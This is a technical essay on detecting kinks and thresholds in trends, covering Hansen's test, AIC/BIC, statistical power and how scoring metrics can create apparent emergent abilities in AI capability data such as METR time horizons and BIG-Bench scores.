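Hansen's test statistic, T, is 5.66, below the 10% critical value of 7.1. The bootstrap p-value is 0.15, so the test does not reject a straight line. The confidence intervals for the threshold and the slope are calculated by assuming that a kink exists, so they cannot be evidence for one. Comparing 5.66 with the chi-squared distribution would have given a p-value of 0.017, but that comparison is valid only if the threshold of 43.8% was chosen in advance.

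A shortcut based on Davies's work comes close to the bootstrap result. If the statistic rises to a single peak as ψ varies and then falls, the p-value is at most P(χ² > T) + √(2T/π)·e^(−T/2). This is a special case of the formula alexecon gives in *The 'Davies' Test*, a thread on a statistics-software forum. For T = 5.66 the limit is 0.13, slightly below the bootstrap's 0.15, partly because the shortcut ignores the unequal noise that the bootstrap allows for. The shortcut works for only one threshold. Estima, which publishes the RATS statistics package, notes in its documentation that Davies's correction covers a single unidentified parameter and that economists have misapplied it to models with two.

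Hansen called the result inconclusive. Using other data, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2017), in *Testing for a debt-threshold effect*, rejected the hypothesis of no threshold at the 5% level in most of their tests. In their post-war sample, they estimated a debt threshold near 30% of GDP, with median growth 1 percentage point lower in countries above it. They found no evidence of a threshold around 90%, the figure in the original debate.

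### How AIC and BIC count a threshold

Many analysts skip the test and compare scores that reward fit and penalize parameters. With normally distributed errors and p parameters, the two most common are

- AIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + 2p
- BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + p·ln(n)

and lower is better. Going from a line to a hinge reduces the first term by n·ln(1 + T/n). The hinge adds two parameters, d and ψ, so the penalty rises by 4 for AIC and by 2·ln(n) for BIC.

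In the debt example, the first term is 5.6 lower for the hinge than for the straight line under both criteria. The hinge raises AIC's penalty by 4 and BIC's by 10.8, so AIC is 1.6 lower for the hinge, while BIC is 5.2 lower for the straight line. If the analyst forgot to count ψ as a parameter, which is easy to do when the software fits each candidate as an ordinary regression, BIC would be 0.2 lower for the hinge.

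Counting the threshold ψ as one ordinary parameter can still favor the hinge too much, because searching for the best threshold gives more chances to fit noise. The table shows upper limits on how often a hinge would score better than a straight line when the true relationship is straight, for 20 evenly spaced models and a search over the middle 70% of the scale. The limits come from the small-sample version of Davies's approach.

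| How the analyst counts ψ | False kinks with AIC | False kinks with BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | up to 63% | up to 40% |
| As one parameter | up to 26% | up to 11% |
| As three parameters | up to 5% | up to 1% |

The last row is included because of a result about jumps. AIC's penalty is meant to correct for how much better a model fits its own data than new data. *Change-point model selection via AIC* (Ninomiya, 2015) calculated this difference for models with change-points and found that each change-point should add 6 to the penalty instead of 2, as if it were three parameters. For a kink, where the lines must meet, the same kind of calculation leaves the penalty at 2. The standard count is therefore reasonable for predicting new scores from a curve that has a kink, but it does not keep false kinks rare when the curve is straight.

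The problem gets worse when the number of thresholds is also unknown. *The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem* (2024), a review of methods for finding several jumps, reports that AIC often substantially overestimates their number. It also discusses a modified BIC whose penalty depends on both the number and location of the jumps. However, Reschenhofer (2013), in *Non-monotonic penalizing for the number of structural breaks*, cites a comparison by Bai and Perron in which a criterion with a heavier penalty than BIC did better when there was no break but much worse when there was one.

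An analyst who prefers AIC or BIC can still get a valid p-value by bootstrapping the difference in score between the hinge and the line. For a given sample size, that difference depends only on T, so bootstrapping it gives the same p-value as bootstrapping T, however many parameters the analyst counts for the threshold.

### When a real kink goes undetected

A kink is hard to detect because a straight line can approximate it closely. Suppose the kink is in the middle of the range of scale, and the largest model lies two standard deviations of the noise above the old trend. The best-fitting straight line through all the models is steeper than the old trend, and the typical gap between that line and the true curve is only 0.29 standard deviations.

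For evenly spaced models, the strength of the evidence is

(d·R/s)·√(n·q³(1 − q)³/3),

where R is the range of scale, s is the standard deviation of the noise and q is the fraction of the range before the threshold. This is the change of slope divided by its standard error when the threshold is known. Doubling the slope change has the same effect as halving the noise or testing four times as many models. The cubes make the position of the threshold very important. The next table gives the approximate number of models needed for an 80% chance of detecting the kink with a 5% test that allows for the search.

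| Position of the kink | Slope change adds 4 standard deviations over the full range | Slope change adds 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway along | 125 | 35 |
| 70% of the way | 210 | 55 |
| 80% of the way | 470 | 120 |

With 20 models, the test would detect the larger of these slope changes only about half the time, even with the kink in the ideal position.

Hansen measured the power of a test at the 10% level in his simulations of the US debt series. The test detected a slope change of 0.04 in 24% of simulations, 0.06 in 38%, 0.10 in 72% and 0.16 in 98%. He had estimated a change of 0.10 from the real data. If that is the true value, the test would miss it in about three in ten datasets of this kind, so a p-value of 0.15 is weak evidence for a straight line.

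Not knowing the location reduces power for jumps too. *Exact Post-Selection Inference for Changepoint Detection and Other Generalized Lasso Problems* (2016) simulated a single jump in the middle of a series and tested it after an algorithm had chosen its location, using BIC to set the number of steps. The tests corrected for that choice, but with 80 observations they still had noticeably less power than an ordinary comparison of means with 20 observations and a known location.

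Recent changes are often the ones people most want to know about, but they are the hardest to detect. According to Hansen's lecture slides, searches over the middle 70% of a sample have low power against breaks near its end. Andrews devised a test for that case, which checks whether the last few observations fit the old relation unusually badly compared with earlier runs of the same length. The test can suggest that something has changed, but a few observations are not enough to distinguish a new slope from a temporary deviation.

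When a test fails to reject a constant slope, the analyst can still report which slope changes it would probably have detected. With 20 models and a possible kink 80% of the way along, the test would probably have detected only very large changes.

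## When a smooth curve or two groups of models fit as well

The tests for a change of slope compare a hinge with a straight line, so a small p-value is evidence only against the line. A hinge will usually also fit better than a line when the data follow a smooth bend, contain a jump or mix two kinds of AI model.

A hinge can fit better than a straight line and still put the change in the wrong place. Suppose scores jump halfway along the scale but the slope stays the same. The best-fitting hinge removes about 11% of the straight line's misfit, which is enough to reject the line if there are many models or the jump is large. But its kink falls either a quarter of the way along, as an acceleration, or three quarters of the way along, as a slowdown, rather than at the jump.

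### Finding a break in a smooth trend

Climate researchers disagree about whether global warming has sped up, and some of them look for a date at which the trend in temperature changes slope. Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, proved that this kind of test will eventually find a break in a trend that has none. The theorem has three conditions:

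- The data are a trend plus stationary noise, whose size does not grow over time.
- The trend is a straight line plus either β·t·log(t) or β·t^δ, with β above 0 and δ above 1. Both curves steepen continuously.
- The analyst fits separate lines before and after each candidate date, each with its own level and slope, and leaves out a fixed fraction of dates at both ends.

Let ρ be the share of the single line's RSS that splitting the data removes. The theorem states that, as the record gets longer, the probability approaches one that ρ exceeds some fixed positive number at every candidate date. The test statistic is

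F = (n − 4)/2 · ρ/(1 − ρ),

so it grows without limit as n increases, and the test rejects the unbroken line with probability approaching one.

The proof relies on the curve getting steeper throughout. A line fitted to the later part of the data must then be steeper than one fitted to the earlier part, wherever the split falls. A single line cannot match both slopes, and the misfit that splitting would avoid is a fixed share of the total. The noise becomes negligible because the curve's departure from a straight line keeps growing while the noise does not. If the trend is straight, splitting the data only fits noise, so ρ shrinks in proportion to 1/n and F stays bounded.

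If the data follow a parabola without noise, splitting them in the middle and fitting a line to each half removes 94% of a single line's RSS. Even a split 15% of the way along removes 56%. AI researchers often add models within a range of scale they have already covered instead of extending the range, but F still rises with the number of models. If the curvature contributes as much to the single line's RSS as the noise does, F for a split in the middle is about 7 with 20 models and 87 with 200.

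Refitting the threshold as new data arrive offers a partial check, because a real kink should stay near the same date. If the true curve is a parabola and the models are evenly spaced in time, the best-fitting kink is always in the middle of the data, so two more years of data will move it forward by a year.

### How close a parabola comes to a kink

With a realistic amount of data, a hinge is hard to tell apart from a smooth curve. If the slope rises by d at the middle of a range of width R, the hinge is a straight line plus (dR/4)·|u|, where u runs from −1 at one end of the range to 1 at the other. Because |u| − u² is between 0 and 1/4, the curve u² + 1/8 stays within 1/8 of |u|. Scaled by dR/4, this means a parabola can stay within dR/32 of the hinge across the range, and no parabola does better. The best straight line misses by up to dR/8, four times as much.

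Suppose an index of AI ability starts at 100, gains 8 points a year for two years and then gains 15 points a year for two more. The change in slope, d, is 7 points a year and the time span, R, is 4 years, so the parabola is never more than 0.875 points from the two-slope line.

| Year | Kinked curve | Closest parabola | Closest straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100.9 | 96.5 |
| 1 | 108 | 107.1 | 108 |
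| 2 | 116 | 116.9 | 119.5 |
| 3 | 131 | 130.1 | 131 |
| 4 | 146 | 146.9 | 142.5 |
| 5 (forecast) | 161 | 167.1 | 154 |
| 6 (forecast) | 176 | 190.9 | 165.5 |

Two years after the data end, the curves are 15 points apart, because the kinked curve keeps gaining 15 points a year while the parabola, which was gaining 18.5 a year when the data ended, continues to accelerate.

The temperature record has the same problem, even with 672 monthly observations from 1970 to 2025. Vera-Valdés fitted a parabola and the t·log(t) curve to five datasets, adjusting for El Niño and solar activity. With their straight-line parts removed, the two curves have a correlation of 0.97, about the same as a parabola and a hinge with its kink in the middle. The parabola implies warming of 2.18–2.38 °C by 2050, and the t·log(t) curve implies 1.96–2.16 °C. When Vera-Valdés estimated the exponent δ from the data, all values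 from 2 to 8 fit nearly equally well, with the RSS varying by at most 2.2%.

Repeated testing is also a problem when data keep arriving. Vera-Valdés tested for acceleration in 432 successive versions of the record, each a month longer than the last. With a correction for repeated testing, the t·log(t) curve showed significant acceleration in three of the five datasets, beginning in 2023 or 2024. Without the correction, acceleration in those three would have appeared significant six to seven and a half years earlier. Anyone who refits a capability trend after each new model release needs a similar correction.

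### One equation for sharp and gentle bends

An analyst can also let the data determine how sharp the bend is. Caballero and colleagues brought a curve of this kind to AI scaling in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, having borrowed the idea from astrophysics. With one break, the equation is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/x₀)^(1/f))^(−c₁f).

Here x is scale, x₀ is the scale where the break occurs, and y is usually an error rate or a loss. The constant a is the level that y approaches at very large scale. On logarithmic axes, c₀ is the rate of decline before the break and c₀ + c₁ is the rate after it.

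The constant f sets the sharpness. With a at zero, z = log x and ψ = log x₀, taking logarithms gives

log y = log b − c₀z − c₁·f·log(1 + e^((z − ψ)/f)).

The expression f·log(1 + e^((z − ψ)/f)) is a rounded version of max(0, z − ψ), the term that creates the kink in a hinge. It differs most at the threshold, where it is 0.69f too high. As f shrinks to zero, the curve becomes an exact hinge. The change of slope goes from 5% to 95% complete while scale grows by a factor of 361^f:

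| Sharpness f | Growth in scale during the bend |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 times |
| 0.5 | 19 times |
| 1 | 361 times |

If neighboring models differ tenfold in size, the data can't distinguish an f of 0.1 from zero.

Caballero and colleagues compared this curve with four simpler ones by fitting each to smaller scales and predicting larger ones. Theirs gave the best predictions on 69% of 72 image-classification tasks and 75% of 20 language tasks. The runner-up was best on 14% and 10%. This is good evidence that scaling curves often bend, but weaker evidence for thresholds, because the same equation can also describe very gradual bends. The paper counts any curve with at least one break as "emergent", however gentle the break.

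The equation did not predict a sharp break before the data reached it. Researchers trained small models on four-digit addition with different amounts of training data and averaged more than 1,000 runs for each amount. The curve breaks at about 415 training examples, but they could extrapolate it accurately only when the fitted data extended to at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation without noise, they needed data up to about 415 examples.

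This flexibility also requires more data. A curve with one break has six constants to estimate, and GPT-3 came in eight sizes. Caballero and colleagues fitted the curve to the seven smaller sizes and successfully predicted the largest model's performance on some tasks, but they warn that many other tasks would need considerably more than seven points. To choose the number of breaks, they suggest holding out the few largest models in the fitting data and picking the number that best predicts their performance.

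Researchers still use related curves. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) cites Caballero and colleagues and fits loss as a constant plus two power laws of compute. This sum has no separate sharpness constant. After the constant term is subtracted, the slope on logarithmic axes can only become shallower as compute increases, so the curve can describe a slowdown but not an acceleration. If the two exponents differ by 0.1, the curve behaves like the equation above with f = 10, and the bend spans more than 25 orders of magnitude of compute.

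### Two groups of models

A trend fitted to all models together can bend even if no group of models changes its rate of progress. Suppose ordinary language models and reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, both gain 8 points a year, but reasoning models always score 10 points higher. No reasoning models exist for the first two years. Their share of new releases then rises steadily to 100% over the next two.

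The average score of new models rises by 8 points a year until year 2, then by 13 points a year until year 4. This is an exact hinge, even though each group improves at a constant rate. Extending the hinge past year 4 would give 13 points a year, but the rate returns to 8 once every new model is a reasoning model. A chart of only the best model at each date shows a 10-point jump in year 2 rather than a hinge.

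The usual remedy is to add a label for each group to the regression and check whether the threshold term still improves the fit. Two groups also increase the scatter midway through the transition, when half the models are 5 points above the average and half are 5 below, whereas a kink shared by all models does not. Both checks need a period in which developers release both kinds of model. If every model before some date belongs to one group and every model after it to the other, the label and a jump at that date are the same variable.

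In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) built a statistical model with two such groups from time horizons published by METR, a research organization that tests AI on tasks with known human completion times. They selected 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. In their equation, an AI model's horizon is its base ability multiplied by a bonus that only reasoning models receive. The base ability and the bonus each follow a sigmoid in the release date, an S-shaped curve that steepens until an inflection point and then levels off.

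The reasoning and non-reasoning models barely overlap in time. Of the 15 models, only the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is clearly a non-reasoning model released after o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. These data therefore can't show whether reasoning models follow a separate trend or whether all progress sped up in late 2024.

Ge and colleagues also proved that a product of sigmoids with staggered inflection points grows exponentially at first and eventually levels off. They suggest that successive technologies could sustain apparently exponential growth in this way. But the logarithm of a sigmoid curves downward everywhere, so the growth rate of such a product can only fall. New technologies of this type could delay a slowdown but couldn't accelerate growth, so the acceleration in Ge and colleagues' fitted model must come from the reasoning bonus, which begins abruptly.

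### Choosing between curves

AIC and BIC can compare any set of curves fitted to the same data. In the temperature study, BIC is 41–106 points lower for the parabola than for a straight line, and 8–22 points lower than for the t·log(t) curve. Even the smaller gap would be strong evidence by the usual rules of thumb, but they assume independent errors, and temperatures in neighboring months are correlated. The uncertainty bands for the projections from the parabola and the t·log(t) curve overlap at every date up to 2050.

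With few AI models, the criteria may select the wrong shape. Suppose 20 evenly spaced models scatter with a standard deviation of 2 points around the index that accelerates from 8 to 15 points a year. Fitting a parabola instead of the true hinge typically raises the first term of BIC by only 1.2. The hinge's extra parameter lowers that term by about 1 more by fitting noise, but adds 3 to the penalty, so the parabola has the lower BIC on average.

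Predicting new data is a more direct test, but the result depends on which data the analyst holds out. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-examines METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 software tasks. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human takes to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve shared by all 26 models. They divided the 79 families of similar tasks into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. Keeping families together prevented near-copies of a test task from appearing in the data used for fitting.

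Nguyen and Fithian's curve, which has one shape estimated from all the AI models together, did better on all 12 of their measures of accuracy. It is nearly flat for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. METR had earlier tried a separate flexible curve for each model, which did not improve on straight lines. Nguyen and Fithian think this was probably because the models did not share a curve shape.

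That test uses task difficulty and not release dates. To compare trends over time, an analyst has to hold out the most recent models, and a short held-out period may reveal little. A parabola fitted to the first three years of the kinked index above predicts the fourth year to within 1.2 points, but its error is 6.4 points by the end of the fifth year.

### Averaging instead of choosing

When several curves fit about equally well, an analyst can take a weighted average of their forecasts. The weights are commonly proportional to e^(−BIC/2), so a curve whose BIC is 2 points higher gets 37% as much weight. In the example with 20 models, typical weights are 70% for the parabola, 29% for the hinge and under 1% for the straight line. The weighted forecast for year 6 is about 185, while the true curve reaches 176. Reporting the range from 176 to 190 shows that the shape is uncertain, which a forecast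 from the parabola alone would not, though averaging does not make up for a lack of data.

The same method can average over thresholds. Every candidate ψ has the same number of parameters, so the weights are proportional to RSS^(−n/2). In the earlier example with six models and a flat start, ψ = 3 gets 91% of the weight, ψ = 2.5 gets 4% and ψ = 3.5 gets 5%. Averaging hinges with kinks in different places produces a curve with several small corners. On a fine grid this curve looks like a smooth bend, so a smooth averaged curve isn't evidence that progress was smooth.

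*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* notes that most methods for scaling laws still report a single best curve. That can hide other curves that fit about as well but give different forecasts. The forum post *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four trends in ability to METR's task results and scored how well each predicted results left out of the fit. The scores differed by at most about 6 points, which the post treated as a tie. But the average date at which AI reaches a one-month time horizon was September 2028 for a linear trend and November 2027 for a quadratic one, and with a trend that levels off, AI almost never reached it.

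In a comment on the post, Korenblit added a hinge. It fit best with a break in early 2024, where the slope rose from 0.41 to 3.14. Stacking, which weights models to make their combined predictions as accurate as possible, gave the hinge 64% of the weight and the linear trend the rest. That weight is not the probability that a kink exists. Korenblit reported that the two curves fit almost equally well and called the result "a lean, not a clear win".

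### A plateau that did not arrive

Ge and colleagues also fitted a single sigmoid to the 15 time horizons, without separating the groups. Its inflection point was 6 June 2025, which had already passed, and they concluded that a plateau was at least as plausible as continued exponential growth. They compared the curves by mean squared error on the same models they had fitted them to.

| Curve | Mean squared error |
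|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 |
| Base ability and reasoning, both sigmoid | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base ability and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 |

The single sigmoid has three parameters and METR's exponential has two, but the extra parameter does not explain the difference in fit. AIC would favor the sigmoid by about 36 points even after penalizing it for that parameter. More seriously, Ge and colleagues chose the sigmoid to minimize squared errors in the horizon itself and then judged both curves by that measure, while METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon.

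The choice of target, minutes or their logarithm, determines how much each model affects the comparison. With minutes, the result depends mostly on the last few models. Missing a two-hour horizon by 20% is an error of 24 minutes, or 576 when squared, while missing GPT-4's four-minute horizon by half gives a squared error of only 4. METR (2026) describes its error bars as historically about a factor of two in each direction, so the uncertainty in minutes grows with the horizon and logarithms are more suitable. The typical errors of the two curves, 5 and 18 minutes, are both small compared with the uncertainty in a two-hour horizon.

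Ge and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested the curves on the same data they used to fit them, that their models had more parameters, and that the comparison was unfair because the fitting methods differed. They presented the plateau as a plausible alternative and did not claim to have ruled out exponential growth.

Later models did not follow the sigmoid. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which for this curve was June 2025, so it could never exceed twice its level at that date. The best public models had a horizon of about one hour in March 2025, so even if that had doubled by June, the ceiling would be only about four hours. METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. This alone was weak evidence against the plateau, because the 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. But in November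 2026 METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on a newer and harder set of tasks.

The exponential was also too low. At METR's original doubling time of seven months, a one-hour horizon in March 2025 would have grown to only about seven hours by November 2026.

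## How the performance measure can create a threshold

A test score can differ from the ability behind it because of luck or because of the scoring rule. Luck includes which questions the test happens to contain and which answers the model gives. It scatters scores around the true curve without changing its shape, which makes a threshold harder to detect and widens the interval for its location. A scoring rule can change the shape of the curve by turning equal gains in ability into unequal gains in score, and a longer test does not correct this.

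Luck in test scores increases the number of models needed to detect a kink. Suppose models scatter around a capability curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, and each takes a 100-question test on which it scores about 50%. The test adds a standard error of 5 points, which raises the total scatter to 5.8 points. Detecting a given kink then takes 3.8 times as many models as it would without the test error. With 1,000 questions, it takes only 1.3 times as many.

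### Ten correct tokens in a row

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a model's chance of getting each token right rises in a straight line from 0.5 to 0.9 while training compute grows 10,000-fold. An answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right, a rule called exact match. If errors on different tokens are independent, the exact-match score is the per-token accuracy raised to the tenth power.

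| Training compute | Per-token accuracy | Exact match | Chance of scoring zero on 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.6% | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.7 | 2.8% | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 10.7% | under 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.9 | 34.9% | under 0.001 |

A typical result on 100 questions would be 0, 0, 3, 11 and 35 correct answers. The best-fitting hinge has a kink at about 500 times the smallest model's compute, where the slope rises from 1.5 to 24 points per tenfold increase. It reduces the residual sum of squares from 219 for a straight line to 1.5, even though per-token accuracy has no kink.

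The kink comes from the tenth power, so it would still be at about 500 with a million questions. The short test only makes the flat stretch look flatter. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes the same effect for chains of reasoning steps, where longer chains give sharper apparent thresholds.

### What a score of zero leaves open

A model that answers 0 out of 100 questions correctly could have a true success rate as high as 3%, the upper limit of a 95% interval. The three smallest models in the example all fall within that range, though their success rates differ by up to a factor of 29. A tester would need to ask the smallest model about 3,100 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing even one correct answer.

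Repeated sampling is a solution that takes fewer resources. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had models answer each question repeatedly until an answer passed, up to about 100,000 times. They estimated the success rate by dividing the number of passes by the number of tries. Small models that would score zero on an ordinary test succeeded about once in 100,000 tries, and this rate rose steadily with model size.

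Hu and colleagues then used models of up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the scores of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. On one set of coding problems they predicted 5.987% and the model scored 5.990%, which is the 0.05% error reported in their abstract. The same method missed three other results by 1.7%, 2.9% and 19%. Those are still good forecasts of scores that are mostly below 5%, but the model was only 1.6 times as large as the largest one used to predict its scores.

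### The mirage argument

The best-known case against emergent abilities is Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* The argument runs as follows:

1. A model's loss on each token falls smoothly with its number of parameters N, for example as (N/c)^α, where α is negative.
2. The probability of the correct token is e^(−loss), so it rises smoothly too.
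3. If a correct answer needs L correct tokens and errors are independent, accuracy is about e^(−L·(N/c)^α).
4. On a logarithmic size axis, this curve stays near zero and then climbs steeply, like the published examples of emergence.
5. Token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct an answer, is about L times the per-token error rate. It improves smoothly on the very same answers.

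Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo conclude that the metric causes the sharpness, and that small tests and too few large models contribute to it. They acknowledge that their independence assumption is false and use it as an approximation.

The argument depends most on its first premise, that the loss on one task's answers falls smoothly. Loss averaged over a large body of text does fall smoothly, but that average can be smooth even if each of thousands of tasks improves suddenly, as long as they improve at different model sizes.

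In the equation in step 3, changing L has the same effect as changing c, so a longer answer moves the curve to the right on a logarithmic axis without making it steeper. If loss falls with the square root of model size, a ten-token answer needs a model 100 times larger than a one-token answer to reach the same accuracy. Accuracy on a single token already starts flat and then climbs steeply, so exact match here moves the climb to larger models. Exact match does create the bend in the earlier example, where per-token accuracy rises in a straight line.

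### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested the argument by having four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When answers had four or five digits, accuracy rose sharply with model size, while token edit distance improved smoothly. Testing with more questions showed that even the smallest model beat chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the argument predicts.

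These results show that small models had made progress that did not appear in their accuracy scores. They are weaker evidence about the shape of the curve, because there was no model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters.

The second test used BIG-Bench, a collection of at least 220 tasks with published scores for several model families. Possible emergence appeared under at most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics. Jason Wei, who led the 2022 survey of emergent abilities, had compiled a list of cases by hand, and two metrics accounted for more than 92% of them: exact match and multiple-choice grade, which gives credit only if the correct option has the highest probability. The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of BIG-Bench scores use those two metrics. If most do, most emergent abilities would appear under them whatever the cause.

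The figure of 5 metrics comes from an "emergence score", which divides the range of a model family's scores by the typical step between neighboring models. Eight models whose scores rose in equal steps would get 7, while GPT-3's three-digit addition results get 321. But the formula ignores model sizes, so it treats a 13-fold increase in parameters the same as a twofold increase. When most models score near zero, the typical step is also mainly test noise.

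Some tasks looked emergent for Google's LaMDA models when scored by multiple-choice grade. When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo rescored them with the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the model's probabilities, the sharp rises disappeared.

The third test produced apparent emergence in image models. Small networks that compress and reconstruct images improved smoothly when scored by average error, but the ability seemed to appear suddenly when the score was the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff. Requiring a network to classify several handwritten characters correctly in a row had a similar effect. These experiments show that a metric can produce a sharp rise by itself, but not that metrics produced the sharp rises seen in language models.

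Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also warn about multiple comparisons. With 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, some combinations would look emergent by chance. They count about a million combinations, but multiplying these figures gives about 88,000, which is still enough for their concern to apply.

The paper's claim weakened between versions. The May 2023 preprint describes metric choice as "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. The published version says metric choice may be responsible for some of them and that others might be genuinely abrupt.

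### Multiple choice, guessing and saturation

Multiple-choice grading reduces a continuous quantity to right or wrong on each question. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes accuracy in general as the probability that a hidden score exceeds a cutoff. If the questions are similar in difficulty, accuracy can rise abruptly even when the hidden score improves steadily. Suppose the hidden score rises by one unit per tenfold increase in compute, and ignore guessing. If question difficulty has a standard deviation of 0.5 units, accuracy climbs from 10% to 90% over a 19-fold increase in compute. If the standard deviation is 2 units, the same climb takes a 130,000-fold increase.

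Wrong answer options distort the measure in a different way. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) followed the calculation from log-probability to accuracy in five model families. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. Comparing the correct option only with the other listed options reduced that share to 40%, and converting the result to accuracy reduced it further.

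A model can double the probability of the correct answer and still choose a wrong one whose probability grew faster. So although taking the tenth root of exact match recovers per-token accuracy, no formula can recover the correct answer's log-probability from multiple-choice accuracy. The Brier score did not restore the lost correlation either, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. A model family's accuracy may therefore remain unpredictable even if its Brier score improves smoothly.

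Guessing puts a floor under the average score on multiple-choice tests. A model that knows 5% of the answers to four-option questions and guesses the rest will average about 29%. On 100 questions the standard error is 4.5 points, so its score is hard to distinguish from the 25% that pure guessing gives. If guesses never succeeded, the model would average 5% and would score zero less than 1% of the time. Subtracting 25 points and rescaling does not help, because this stretches the noise as much as the signal. Hu and colleagues' repeated sampling does not solve the problem either, because a model that keeps guessing will soon get the right answer by chance.

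Scores also have a ceiling, which errors in the answer key can lower below 100%. If the log-odds of success rise by one unit with each new model, scores might run 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. An analyst would find an acceleration in the first four scores alone and a slowdown in the last four alone. A ceiling can also hide a real acceleration among the newest models, because their scores are closest to it.

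Total performance can stay flat while performance on easy and hard questions moves in opposite directions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted questions by difficulty and tested 56 models. On hard questions, performance first fell with scale and then rose, partly because smaller models overlooked words such as "doesn't". On easy questions, it rose, fell and rose again. These changes roughly canceled out in the total until performance was improving on both groups. Scoring the groups separately reveals the opposing trends, although using a continuous score did not remove the sharp rise on every task.

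### Stretching the vertical axis

Even a perfectly measured kink depends on the units of performance. The index from the previous section reads 100, 108, 116, 131 and 146 in successive years, so its annual gain rises from 8 points to 15. If each point above 116 counted as 8/15 of a point, the series would be a straight line: 100, 108, 116, 124 and 132. Rescaling doesn't change the models' ranking, so if the tests establish only which model is better, neither version is more correct.

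As with the horizontal axis, a smooth stretch cannot remove an exact corner. The stretch above removes the corner only because it has its own corner at 116. But five observations are not enough to show that there is a corner, and a smooth stretch can map the same five values onto the same straight line.

The ten-token example gives different trends on four reasonable axes:

| Vertical axis | Change with each tenfold increase in compute | Trend |
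|---|---|---|
| Per-token accuracy | +10, +10, +10, +10 points | Steady |
| Odds of a correct token, logarithmic | ×1.50, ×1.56, ×1.71, ×2.25 | Speeding up |
| Exact match | +0.5, +2.2, +7.9, +24.1 points | Speeding up |
| Exact match, logarithmic | ×6.2, ×4.7, ×3.8, ×3.2 | Slowing down |

Researchers in other fields face the same problem with interactions, where the effect of one variable depends on another. A kink is an interaction because the effect of an AI model's scale differs on either side of the threshold. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains that, for any interaction in which the lines do not cross, some change of measurement scale can remove it. Conversely, *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* shows that in genetics, if effects add up on one measurement scale, any nonlinear change of that scale creates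 interactions, which are detectable in a large enough sample. A test for a kink with enough AI models would likewise reject a straight line on almost every measurement scale.

Some findings remain true when scores are rescaled in any way that preserves their order. If performance falls and then rises, no such rescaling can turn it into steady improvement. Similarly, if one developer's models reach each score with a tenth of the compute that another's need, rescaling the scores doesn't change that ratio.

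This matters for indices whose units come from a statistical model. The ECI, for example, assumes that benchmark scores follow an S-shaped logistic curve as ability rises. For a typical benchmark, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of ability, and going from 88% to 95% counts as almost another. If the curve were a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the second gain would count as only 0.3 units. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* cites a comparison in which the two curves fitted benchmark data about equally well (R² of 0.864 and 0.868).

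According to the essay, this choice is fairly minor because the index has a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' simple ranking. A larger concern in the essay is that newer benchmarks separate models more finely than older ones, which could make steady progress look faster. The essay also notes that METR's time horizon roughly doubles for every 6-point gain in the share of tasks completed, so linear growth in that share corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon.

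Even if an index gained more points per year after 2024, concluding that ability improved faster requires a reason to think each point represents the same gain in ability. Analysts can at least choose the scale before looking for a kink, then repeat the test on another scale. *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* recommends using log-odds by default for outcomes between 0 and 1, and reporting results on two or more scales when the right one is uncertain. A kink that appears on only one scale is weak evidence of a change in ability.

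### Wei's replies

Wei answered the critics in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023). His main reply is that people often want exactly correct answers. For 15 + 23, an answer of 37 is closer to the correct 38 than −2.591 is, but any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary. Hu and colleagues similarly object that a smooth alternative metric does not explain why the metric people care about rises suddenly.

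Exact match is still worth reporting because someone who needs a working program gains little when a model goes from getting none of it right to getting most of it right. A sharp rise in exact match supports a claim about useful output, but it does not show that anything changed abruptly inside the model. In the ten-token example, useful answers rise sharply without any such change.

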